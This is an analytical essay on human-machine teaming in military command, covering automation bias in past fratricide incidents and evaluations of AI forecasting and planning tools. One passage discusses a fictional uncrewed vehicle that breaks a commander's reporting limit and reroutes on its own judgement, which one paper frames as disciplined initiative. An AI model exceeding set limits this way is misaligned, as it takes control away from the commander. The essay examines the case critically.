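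The reviewer should also trace where the officer's information comes from. If the machine's label, the picture on the screen and the spoken report all depend on the same radar track, the officer has only one source. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly in this position. Hawley warns more broadly that weapons developers and users claim "positive human control" even when it means little more than having someone at the console, and that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

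A reviewer can ask crew members what will happen if they do nothing, and what each control will do in the current mode. The tactical director in the F/A-18 accident would have answered wrongly about the order to bring launchers to ready. The questions are quick to ask, require no special equipment, and could expose a dangerous misunderstanding before any track appears.

Reviews of these failures should rest on recorded data as far as possible. Several people on the *Vincennes* remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 ft when the ship fired or earlier. The tapes show that it passed that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The witnesses may have been honest, but a reviewer who only interviewed them would have concluded that the aircraft had been diving at the ship.

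### Remedies and what they cost in speed

Crews who have only seen the machine succeed can be trained on its failures. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested this kind of training in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Participants who had learned about automation bias were less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events that the machine failed to announce. Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. Training might therefore have helped more with the Tornado, where the machine gave a wrong answer, than it would with a missile that the system never detected.

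The Army added cases like the 2003 accidents to its Patriot courses and taught operators to query the system's classifications. Hawley still saw similar incidents in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He thinks that courses are too short and that soldiers move to other jobs before they become proficient. He wants difficult cases that develop judgement instead of drills that soldiers pass by pressing the right sequence of buttons. After the *Vincennes* incident, Fogarty similarly proposed that missile exercises include drones flying like airliners close to simulated attackers.

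Training adds little time to an engagement, and a crew that knows the typical failures may even decide faster because it knows which reading to check. The larger burden is providing instructors and simulator hours and keeping people in the job for longer. A crew trained on too many false alarms may also hesitate over a real missile. Hawley recognises this problem of under-trust, and exercises should include enough real attacks to reveal it.

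Giving the crew independent information addresses the problem more directly. A working data link or a second type of identification code could have shown the Patriot crew that the Tornado was friendly. The *Vincennes* needed simpler changes. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and changing the equipment so that its identification requests would follow the chosen track. Neither change would have required a new sensor, and the altitude display would have let Rogers see a reading that his system already had but that nobody was reporting to him correctly.

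How much a check slows a decision depends on who does it and when. On the invented ship, a 20 s call to another ship before each decision would raise the officer's time per decision from 15 s to 35 s, leaving time to deal with only one 300 m/s missile instead of four. If the other ship's data appear automatically beside the track, the check may add only a second or two.

But a shared picture can fail without the crew realising it. On 22 December 2024, after weeks of Houthi missile and drone attacks on American ships, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the call "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the data link had been dropping out beforehand and that the identification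 equipment had several faults. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that officials considered the accident preventable despite the pressure of combat. A display of independent information therefore needs to show when each source last updated, and to mark a missing reply differently when the equipment that sends the identification query is faulty.

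Reducing the workload would have helped the *Vincennes* more than the Patriot crews. The ship's air warfare officer was also its main radio talker for both the air and surface battles, which left him less able to assess the airliner himself. A less experienced officer had taken over the post that might have provided a second check. Fogarty recommended strengthening that post and taking the radio duty away from the air warfare officer. Reassigning that duty should speed up the decision, but it requires another trained person and adds a link where reports can become distorted.

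Taking more work away from an underloaded crew would make things worse. Shorter watches may help, as may regularly having operators classify tracks themselves before they see the machine's answer. Classifying tracks themselves keeps operators' skills in use and gives them their own judgement to compare with the machine's. It takes perhaps 10 or 15 s a track, so it is practical in quiet periods but not during a heavy attack.

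Holding fire by default gives the crew time, but the value of that time seems to have differed between the two accidents. In the Tornado's case, waiting would probably have let the system correct itself. Rogers's air warfare officer wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, which gained about 95 seconds at 380 knots. During that time the reports reaching him became less accurate because nobody compared them with the console. Waiting is useful when new information will arrive or somebody has the job of looking for it.

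The F/A-18 accident also shows that "holding fire" must describe what the equipment does. Standby kept the launchers from firing only until someone made them ready. A safer design would let a crew make the launchers ready but require a separate, clearly labelled action to release a missile. This extra step would delay the response to a ballistic missile by a few seconds, and a battery under heavy attack might not have time for it at every launch.

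After the second shootdown, the US Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This almost certainly reduced the danger to friendly aircraft. Hawley observes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for such approval to be practical, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so this drawback never became visible.

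A default that depends on the type of track would avoid some of this drawback. The system could hold fire on anything that might be an aircraft and release interceptors at tracks that several sensors agree are ballistic missiles. This default would have protected the Tornado only if "might be an aircraft" had included a descending object that the computer had already labelled an anti-radiation missile. Whoever writes the default therefore has to define it by speed, height and path. If it relies on the machine's label, an aircraft mislabelled as a missile will lose its protection.

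## Using machines to forecast and propose options

Having machines forecast and people respond looks safer in two ways than having a crew supervise an automatic weapon. People may have hours rather than a minute to find the machine's mistake, and a wrong forecast does no harm until somebody acts on it. However, an officer can accept a forecast as uncritically as the Patriot crew accepted an icon, and a forecast is harder to check because the event has not happened yet.

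Looking ahead includes four jobs that a designer should allocate separately. For the ship near the strait, they might be:

- warning: a program flags signs that the enemy will try to block the strait within two days;
- predicting an opponent's moves: it estimates which enemy ships will sail, when and by what route;
- generating courses of action: it lists positions the force could take up, with the risks of each;
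- volunteering information: before anyone asks, it alerts the captain that a friendly destroyer will fire a missile across the ship's defended area at 2115.

A warning serves proactive responsibility only if it comes early enough for somebody to prevent the event or prepare for it. Vendors sometimes describe faster detection as anticipation. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, promote alerting software from their company, Scale AI. When a crude sensor picks up something odd, the software automatically directs a better sensor to look. They claim this makes a reactive force proactive. The software would save time, but if the odd object is a missile already in flight, the force is still reacting.

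### Predicting an enemy in a simulated city

From 2004 to 2008 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research in the United States, ran a programme called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID). It dealt with infantry and a few armoured vehicles fighting insurgents in a city. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) lists the programme's two technical problems as keeping predictions of the enemy's actions up to date and detecting deception in the available information.

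RAID predicted actions with two kinds of model. One inferred the mood and goals of each insurgent team from its behaviour, and the other treated the battle as a game and searched through moves and countermoves. Because each side responds to the other, RAID had to assume what the friendly force would do in order to predict what the insurgents would do. Each forecast therefore came with a plan for the friendly force, which the commander could use as a recommendation. If the commander departed from that plan, the forecast would no longer apply, because the insurgents might respond differently.

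*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. A commander with 18 four-person teams and five armoured vehicles fought 20 three-person insurgent teams in a simulated square kilometre of city. Each commander played a scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID's predictions and once with the same kinds of prediction from a staff of four experts. The people playing the insurgents did not know which support the commander had. RAID's forecasts covered up to 30 minutes ahead and took two minutes on average to update.

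The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would do at least that well by chance about 24% of the time. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott give this difference a statistical significance of 81%, below the 95% that researchers usually want. The predictions differed more clearly, with the staff's average error in locating the enemy's future positions twice RAID's. RAID also detected four of the insurgents' nine feints, while the staff detected three.

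These results support the claim that RAID could roughly match a four-person staff, which a commander at that level would not normally have during a battle, but they are much weaker evidence that it was better. Both sides knew where all the forces were, and the organisers paused the battle every 15 minutes for new predictions, so nobody had to read a forecast while fighting. Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an officer can tell when to reject one.

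Kott and Milks (2016) report in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* that commanders in later experiments started with information on only about 20–25% of the opposing force. Kott and Milks measured error by drawing a circle around every estimated position and enlarging the circles until they contained half of the actual positions. The radius was 76 m or less for 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 m or less for 60% of the staff's. These were estimates of the enemy's current positions, so they do not show that RAID could forecast well with partial information. The measure also ignores how large the errors were for the half of the actual positions outside the circles, which may include an ambush.

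RAID's advantage seems to have come partly from human habits. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, report that staff members often applied a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when the insurgents changed tactics. Staffs that conferred more had less accurate pictures of the battle. Conferring may have used up their attention, as Kott and colleagues suggest, but confusing battles could also have made staffs confer more.

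### Sending information before anyone asks

Good crew members volunteer information that others will soon need, which researchers call "pushing" information, as opposed to "pulling" it by asking. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes software that acts as the pilot of a simulated uncrewed aircraft, working with a human navigator and a human photographer. The navigator sends the pilot details of the next target, the pilot agrees a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. All three communicate by text.

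The artificial pilot averaged 889 points in 120 test runs with simple software partners, while human pilots in the later experiment averaged 767. Cooke and colleagues nevertheless expected the artificial pilot to do better alone than in a team. They predicted it would send and request information at the wrong times, back up its teammates poorly and fail to adjust to different people.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, summarise three experiments with student crews. They counted how often crew members pushed and pulled information, and measured how much each crew's pattern of messages repeated itself, from 0% (no repetition) to 100% (perfect repetition). Crews with an artificial pilot were passive and coordinated rigidly. Ordinary human crews were less stable. Crews whose pilot was a trained experimenter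 fell between the two and performed best.

The first of these experiments used no artificial pilot. In ten of the 20 crews, the navigator and photographer believed that the pilot was a machine, although it was another student. These crews were also passive and rigid, so part of the problem came from what people expected of a machine, which better software alone might not fix.

Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, found a related effect. When conditions deteriorated, two humans volunteered more information to each other, but a human and a supposed AI, again played by a person, volunteered less. Trust changed in the same directions. If naval officers behave this way, a forecasting program will get less help from its crew just as its other information is getting worse. A designer should therefore feed facts such as the destroyer's firing plan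 into the program automatically, rather than rely on someone to enter them.

Messages that the program volunteers also take up the officer's time. If the program sends an unnecessary message that takes 15 s to read, an officer who had time to deal with four slow missiles has time for only three. The program should send the 2115 warning well before the attack and hold routine news until the attack is over.

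### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested software that proposes options to battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), lasted about two weeks each. Software teams, mostly from private companies, wrote tools during each sprint, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working unaided.

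The first experiment, in April, concerned which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then tried similar scenarios with the new software. Henley's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), reports a sevenfold cut in average decision time. The battle managers used the software second, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

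In July the task was to match a weapon to a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In September, American, Canadian and British operators and seven software teams worked on complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft to new bases or planning a long-range attack. The best-known result, reported in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), is that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people wrote.

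| | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find permissible and useful actions | Match weapon to target | Build a course of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Average decision time cut sevenfold | Under 10 s; one official gave 8 s against 16 minutes | Under 1 minute against about 19 minutes |
| Number of options | Three times as many valid ones | 30 times as many, or 10 against 3, depending on the account | Several per problem; no total published |
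| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's, but some options unworkable | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

The 97% figure needs qualifying, mostly for reasons that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. It comes from one tool, whose developers had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form the software could use. The organisers had deliberately taken the human operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. Ohlund considered none of the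 tools ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The official accounts do not give the number of options that people wrote. If it was only 25, a rough 95% margin of error around 48% would run from 28% to 68%, far below 97%. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The unequal preparation is a more serious problem, because the experiment may have compared a tool using tidy data with people struggling with untidy data.

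Preparation also takes time. Suppose that developers need three hours to prepare a new dataset, after which the tool solves each problem in one minute and a staff takes 19 minutes. The staff would finish the first nine problems sooner, both would finish the tenth at the same time, and the tool would be ahead after that. Such a tool would be much more useful in a long campaign with stable data than on the first night of an unexpected war.

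In the July experiment, the software's options were not always completely viable, even though the task was narrower, Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). For example, it could pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud. He blamed the short preparation time and expected later versions to include such factors. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) in September. This may reflect real improvement, but it cannot show that the developers had fixed this kind of fault, because the September simulation did not fully include weather either, and organisers added closed airfields and delays by hand.

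Having many options protects a commander less than it seems to when the options share a flaw. If people write three options, each with a 48% chance of being viable, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. But ten options from a program that ignores cloud cover may all fail for the same reason.

Officers also need time to review the options. In July, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 15 seconds each, an officer would need 75 minutes to review the options for one problem. In practice, a program would rank them and show the officer perhaps five, so the ranking rule would eliminate most options before the officer saw them.

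### What is known about Agent Network

The US Department of War announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The system's AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's digital and AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The system builds on software from Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven Smart System, and from Lumbra, a newer company.

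The network combines at least two of the four jobs, warning and generating options. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the network's first uses but doesn't define the term. If it means forecasting where a mobile missile launcher will be in an hour, the network also predicts an opponent's moves. A wrong forecast could then send a weapon to a place where only civilians are, which is far worse than moving a ship unnecessarily.

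The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not establish how much of the analysis and selection people will do. A commander who sees three options within seconds of a report may have no way to learn what the agents discarded.

According to the announcement, the system will undergo rigorous testing and operational evaluation. But the official statements do not include the share of its options that are viable, its rates of false and missed warnings, or a comparison with a human staff. They also omit how the agents behave when sources conflict or a data link fails. The military may keep such results secret, so the lack of published figures does not show that the system works badly, but outsiders have no basis for assuming that the 97% figure from Nevada applies to it.

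Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that AI-enabled tools had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in weeks and had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. He was describing Maven, a related system, and a data platform during Operation Epic Fury. The figures could easily be mistaken for results from Agent Network, which his office leads, but he testified six weeks before it launched. The 13,000 figure also counts targets struck, without measuring how many were the right targets.

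### Staffs that start from a machine's plan

A machine's proposal can change how a staff thinks even when the staff is free to ignore it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. As soon as the organisers allowed it, one team asked a generative AI tool for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players discovered this 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay in correcting the plan.

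Psychologists use the term anchoring for staying too close to the first answer one sees. It is related to automation bias but can also affect people who check the output, because they repair the proposed plan when they should look for a different one. A lieutenant in the September DASH experiment described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Such a plan saves time if only details are missing, but if it requires fuel the force doesn't have, the staff may have to start again with less time than before.

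In another War College exercise that month, young Army strategists wrote policy proposals for a crisis that began with a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the AI tool they used mentioned Taiwan. The exercise does not establish Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, because the scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students overlooked it too, and no second group worked without the tool. The tool was also GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have surpassed. The exercise does show that a machine and a staff can leave out the same thing, so their agreement does not guarantee that the list of concerns is complete.

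Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their evidence anecdotal, recommend that people think about a problem before they put it to the machine. This takes time but preserves some independence and keeps planners in practice. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI could make headquarters smaller and easier to hide, but warns that a staff that gives up planning without machines may be unable to plan when the network fails. The article recommends cutting the routine work of collecting data and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge the AI's output.

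### Forecasts learned from simulated wars

Large wars are rare, so developers often rely on simulated ones. According to Stanley, the Pentagon's Ender's Foundry project uses simulation and data from live exercises to develop new tactics and improve how people and machines work together. Scale AI wants its planning agents to run thousands of simulations overnight to test each course of action. In self-play, a program fights copies of itself and learns from the results, which can produce tactics no human taught it.

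The number of simulations can give a false impression of accuracy. Suppose that a plan to keep the strait open succeeds in 80% of simulated battles, but would succeed only half the time in reality because the simulator's designers left out mines. With 100 runs, the standard error of the simulated success rate, a measure of random variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. The estimate is still 30 points too high, because more runs reduce random error but don't correct a wrong assumption. Reporting "80%, plus or minus 0.8" would be precise but would badly mislead the commander.

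Self-play has the same weakness. Two programs can discover surprising tactics within the simulator's rules, but neither can learn to lay a mine if the simulator doesn't include mines. If the simulator makes radar too reliable, both will learn to depend on it. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly warn that self-play on bad data can teach a machine the wrong lessons.

This problem can also affect testing, as RAID shows. Its developers used the Army's combat simulator to study both sides' tactics, and the experiments ran in a version of the same simulator. A mistake in how the simulator represented urban fighting could therefore have helped RAID in both development and testing. The live insurgent players reduced this risk because they chose their own tactics, but they could do only what the simulator allowed. Data from live exercises should reduce the same risk for Ender's Foundry, though an exercise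 has safety rules and an opposing force that trains in the same army.

Rerunning the plan under different assumptions, including some that the planners consider unlikely, is a useful precaution. If a position near the strait is best with no mines and disastrous with a few, the commander knows to check for mines before moving. The extra runs may take an hour, which is too long during a missile attack but easy to fit into planning for the next day.

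### Opponents who adapt and commanders who take more risk

An enemy who knows about a forecasting system can try to defeat it. Kott and Milks warn that an opponent can hide some facts and display false ones to lead the system towards errors that the opponent can partly predict. This may not require access to the software. The War on the Rocks article gives decoy formations and spoofed signals as examples, and argues that a headquarters with too few analysts might process the false picture more efficiently.

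The RAID experiments did not measure this kind of adaptation. The insurgent players could deceive the friendly side, but they did not know whether they were facing RAID or a human staff. That design suited a fair comparison, but it also kept the players from learning RAID's habits over many games, as a real enemy would over a long campaign. Near the strait, an enemy who noticed that American ships withdrew whenever four tankers left a certain harbour could send out four tankers and then enter the strait unopposed.

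A confident forecast can also lead a commander to accept more risk. In one RAID game, the software identified an enemy team on the friendly flank as "cowardly". The commander left the flank without reinforcements and advanced, and the team never attacked. The decision saved time and may have been right, but one success is not enough to judge whether the risk was reasonable.

Suppose that reinforcing the flank causes 5 units of delay and that an attack on an unprotected flank causes 100. The commander should reinforce if the chance of attack is above 5%. The machine forecasts 2%, so the commander goes ahead without reinforcing. If enemies attack in 15% of the cases where the machine forecasts 2%, leaving the flank open causes an average delay of 15 units, three times the delay from reinforcing it. The commander would have been better off if the machine had given no estimate because it lacked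 a reliable one.

Evidence that forecasts have this effect on commanders is indirect. The closest evidence comes from another DARPA programme, in which soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought simulated battles with plentiful sensors and detailed displays. Kott and colleagues report that commanders interpreted the available information correctly only about 60% of the time and overestimated how complete their picture was. Some underestimated the enemy and advanced into close contact knowing too little, while others overestimated the enemy and slowed down to collect more information. A richer display therefore did not always make commanders bolder. Those displays mostly showed the present, and a forecast might have a stronger or weaker effect.

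### Scoring forecasts and lists of options

Kott and Milks propose scoring a system against an accepted standard such as a human staff. Let S be the true situation, S′ the machine's estimate and S″ the staff's. The machine passes if

P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ,

meaning that it comes closer to the truth than the staff with a probability above a chosen threshold θ. Both must receive the same information. The advantage is that a clever deception makes the problem harder for both, so a machine does not look bad merely because the enemy was good. But if the staff misplaces an enemy fleet by 200 km and the machine by 150 km, the machine passes and the forecast may still be useless. A force therefore needs absolute measures too.

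Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Suppose a program makes 300 forecasts about enemy movements.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

This program is overconfident at both ends of the probability scale. A staff could correct for this by, for example, treating "90%" as 70%, as long as the enemy and the software stay the same. But good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. The forecast events happened in 140 of the 300 cases, so a program that always gave 47% would have been almost perfectly calibrated without helping the commander distinguish one case from another. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between cases. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is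 the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. The program in the table scores 0.223, its corrected version 0.207 and the constant 47% forecast 0.249.

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event. Whether it is long enough depends on what the force has to do. If the force needs nine hours to decide on new positions and reach them, a shorter warning is too late for moving the ships, though it may still help crews get ready. RAID's 30 minutes could be ample for infantry crossing a street but useless for repositioning ships. The force should count the share of events that the system flags at least nine hours ahead, because a few very early warnings can inflate the average lead time.

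Evaluators should measure false alarms as a share of warnings as well as a share of quiet days. Suppose the enemy tries to block the strait on 10 days in 1,000. A system that warns before nine of those days and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others produces about 50 false alarms, so only 15% of its warnings are right. With a stricter setting, it might catch seven attempts with about ten false alarms, and 41% of its warnings would be right. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed blockade would do compared with an unnecessary voyage. These counts also leave out the possibility that a commander who has sailed for nothing five times will ignore the sixth warning.

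Scoring a list of options requires knowing how often the best option was missing, which the published DASH results do not report. Every option on a list can be viable even though a much better one is missing. For example, the program might suggest positioning the ship close to the strait or far away, but omit a position in between that is tolerable whether or not the enemy comes.

To measure how often the machine's list omits the best option, a panel of experienced planners could write down its preferred option for each of 100 exercise problems before seeing the list. If the list contains nothing equivalent or better in 20 cases, an officer choosing from it can find the best option in at most 80. An officer who recognises the best option nine times out of ten when it is listed will find it in only 72. The panel can be wrong too, so evaluators should play out both the panel's option and the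 best listed one where possible, and record the difference in results. They should also note who framed the problem, since the program may have searched well for an answer to the wrong question.

A headquarters can do a smaller version of this during operations by having one planner write down an option before anyone opens the machine's list. This takes a few minutes when there are hours to decide, and over a campaign it builds a record of what the machine tends to leave out.

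## Deciding what the commander must still anticipate

Once software can forecast and list options faster than a staff, the designer has to decide which parts of that work people should keep. For example, a planner who writes down an option before opening the machine's list still does some of the anticipating. Every human input takes time, so keeping more of the work with people can slow decisions. Giving them too little can make the command less adaptive, because people who only pick from a list may not know what to change when events take another course.

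### Human command and machine control

Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, propose a division that they call human command and machine control. They wrote the study at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a research institute in Washington. DARPA paid for it and also originated the concept it examines. Mosaic warfare would replace some large ships, aircraft and troop units with many smaller ones, often uncrewed, that can combine in different ways. A frigate and several uncrewed vessels might take the place of three destroyers, for example. A staff could not keep track of all the possible combinations, so software would handle them as follows:

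1. The commander turns a superior's intent into an overall approach, enters the tasks to complete and estimates the enemy's size and effectiveness.
2. The software finds the units that the commander can currently communicate with and keeps their number manageable. The commander chooses which of them it may use.
3. Each unit bids for tasks by reporting its position, abilities and condition, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers to passengers.
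4. The software simulates combinations of units and tactics, then proposes one or more courses of action.
5. The commander accepts one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.
6. The staff, or eventually the software, sends the orders. Units report when they finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about.

Armed forces usually settle the chain of command and then try to build a network to support it. Clark and colleagues would instead let the available communications determine who commands whom. If jamming split the force, software would divide it into cells, each with its own commander, and predict what the other cells were doing between messages. An officer cut off from headquarters would still have help with planning. Without that help, they argue, junior officers tend to fall back on habits that an enemy can predict.

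The commander's share of this work includes a good deal of anticipation. An estimate of the enemy's effectiveness is a forecast, and so is a list of events that units should report. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to examine the software's proposals closely at first and to accept them more readily as it builds a good record. The commander's share could therefore shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

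### What the Mosaic games found

Clark and colleagues tried the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. The scenarios were an evacuation and support for the government in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a regional power's attack on its neighbours, and an enemy complex of sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. In each game, a "traditional" team planned with a staff and used the forces the Pentagon expected to have. A Mosaic team had a command cell, three planning cells and forces of roughly equal total capability. Its planners entered tasks into a simple stand-in for the control software, which offered three courses of action each turn.

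In the third and hardest game, both teams chose to attack in many places at once. Only the Mosaic team achieved its objectives, and it did so after two of the three phases. It lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's. The Mosaic cells also planned faster and more consistently.

These results concern a concept, because the system did not exist. The organisers assumed that engineers had solved supply, communications, autonomy and machine control problems. They scripted the enemy's actions, so the games could not show whether Mosaic forces would confuse a live opponent. The Mosaic team had more people in total, which may have helped it plan more actions. It also had a different force and a different way of planning, so nobody can tell how much of its success came from dividing the work between commander and software.

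In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of actions by leaving more decisions to subordinate crews. Ordinary delegation may therefore provide some of the benefit of machine control. The improvement did not last, because heavy losses forced the team back into detailed planning, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth.

Mosaic players could change their estimate of the enemy, the priority of each task and the mix of crewed and uncrewed units, and watching the options change helped them understand the software. But they could not write their own plan, so anyone who disliked all three options had to adjust the tasks and try again. Clark and colleagues defend this rule as a guard against habitual tactics. Players accepted most proposals with little question and paid close attention to a single score beside each option, although the score did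 not truly measure the force's capability. Clark and colleagues count this acceptance as evidence that commanders can come to trust such a system. It is weaker evidence that the trust was justified, because the stand-in could not explain how its proposed forces would fight.

### Johnson's case for human orientation

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson separates prediction, which machines can help with, from judgement about what to do. He expects the line between machine analysis and human decision to blur as stressed commanders defer to machines and governments fear that a rival will automate first. Tactical decisions can also have strategic effects, so he thinks restricting AI to tactical tasks would not contain the problem. He concludes that automation makes human orientation, the work of putting observations into context, more important at every level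 of command.

Some of Johnson's reasons are stronger than others. He argues that predictions get worse when data are scarce or an enemy has tampered with them, and that opponents react and change the rules. People can reason from an odd fact to its best explanation, which helps in situations without precedent. This part of his case rests largely on theories of war and complex systems, with little direct comparison of commanders and machines. He wrote in 2022, before staffs commonly used language models that can read a campaign plan together with political reporting. Such a model may have much of the context that he thought machines lacked.

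The case for human judgment is stronger on questions of value, such as how many lives an objective is worth or when a state should step back from a crisis. A better forecast can inform these decisions, but it cannot determine what a country should risk.

Johnson's argument also poses a problem for Mosaic warfare, which relies on junior commanders. He thinks they probably could not judge the machine's reliability while also completing the whole OODA loop. Leaving anticipation to them accomplishes little if they lack the time and training to do it.

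### Mission command with a machine as the subordinate

Armed forces already use mission command to divide foresight between a commander and a subordinate. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, NATO defines mission command as centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution. The commander describes what to achieve but does not necessarily prescribe how.

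Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) ask whether a machine can be that subordinate. Their paper shares its main title, *Meaningful Human Command*, with Devitt's, but Devitt's directive lists bounded actions in advance, while Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine an intent and let it work out the actions. They take six principles common to Western doctrine and revise Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army.

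| Principle | Can a machine meet it? (2020) | Revised answer (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, through a working model of the mission |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Trust fails because it has to run both ways. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle, but the vehicle cannot trust the commander.

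The revised answers rest on a fictional story. A soldier needs surgery, enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, and the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly hidden one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards.

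Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and a good human driver might well do the same. However, the limit applied only while the radio worked. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) use the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for unanticipated machine behaviour that exceeds what the commander intended. The vehicle's behaviour is harder to classify because it broke an instruction in order to serve the intent. Giving intent to a machine includes foreseeing this ambiguity, which the commander could have avoided by saying beforehand which limits still applied without contact.

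The story describes what a capable machine would have to do, but it doesn't show that a machine can do it. Its authors acknowledge that the vehicle is fictional and that shared understanding remains an open research problem. Researchers have mostly measured shared understanding by questioning the humans, and they have no agreed way to measure the machine's part in it.

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, goes further and wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates, with humans owning all the risk. His own experience comes from a hobby project in which agents search for underpriced computer hardware. He also cites published test results in which one recent model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task. A human subordinate who succeeds at difficult work can usually do easy work too. A commander who cannot assume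 this of a machine has to test it on each kind of task, and may have to state limits that a sergeant would find obvious.

### Putting intent in before the options exist

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that human approval of a strike comes too late to keep people in control. By then, they write in Breaking Defense, the person sees only a narrow set of options. Requiring approval at every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They therefore propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, so that human choices limit every automated decision. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts*, apply the proposal to the US Army's planning process and give people and AI complementary roles in it.

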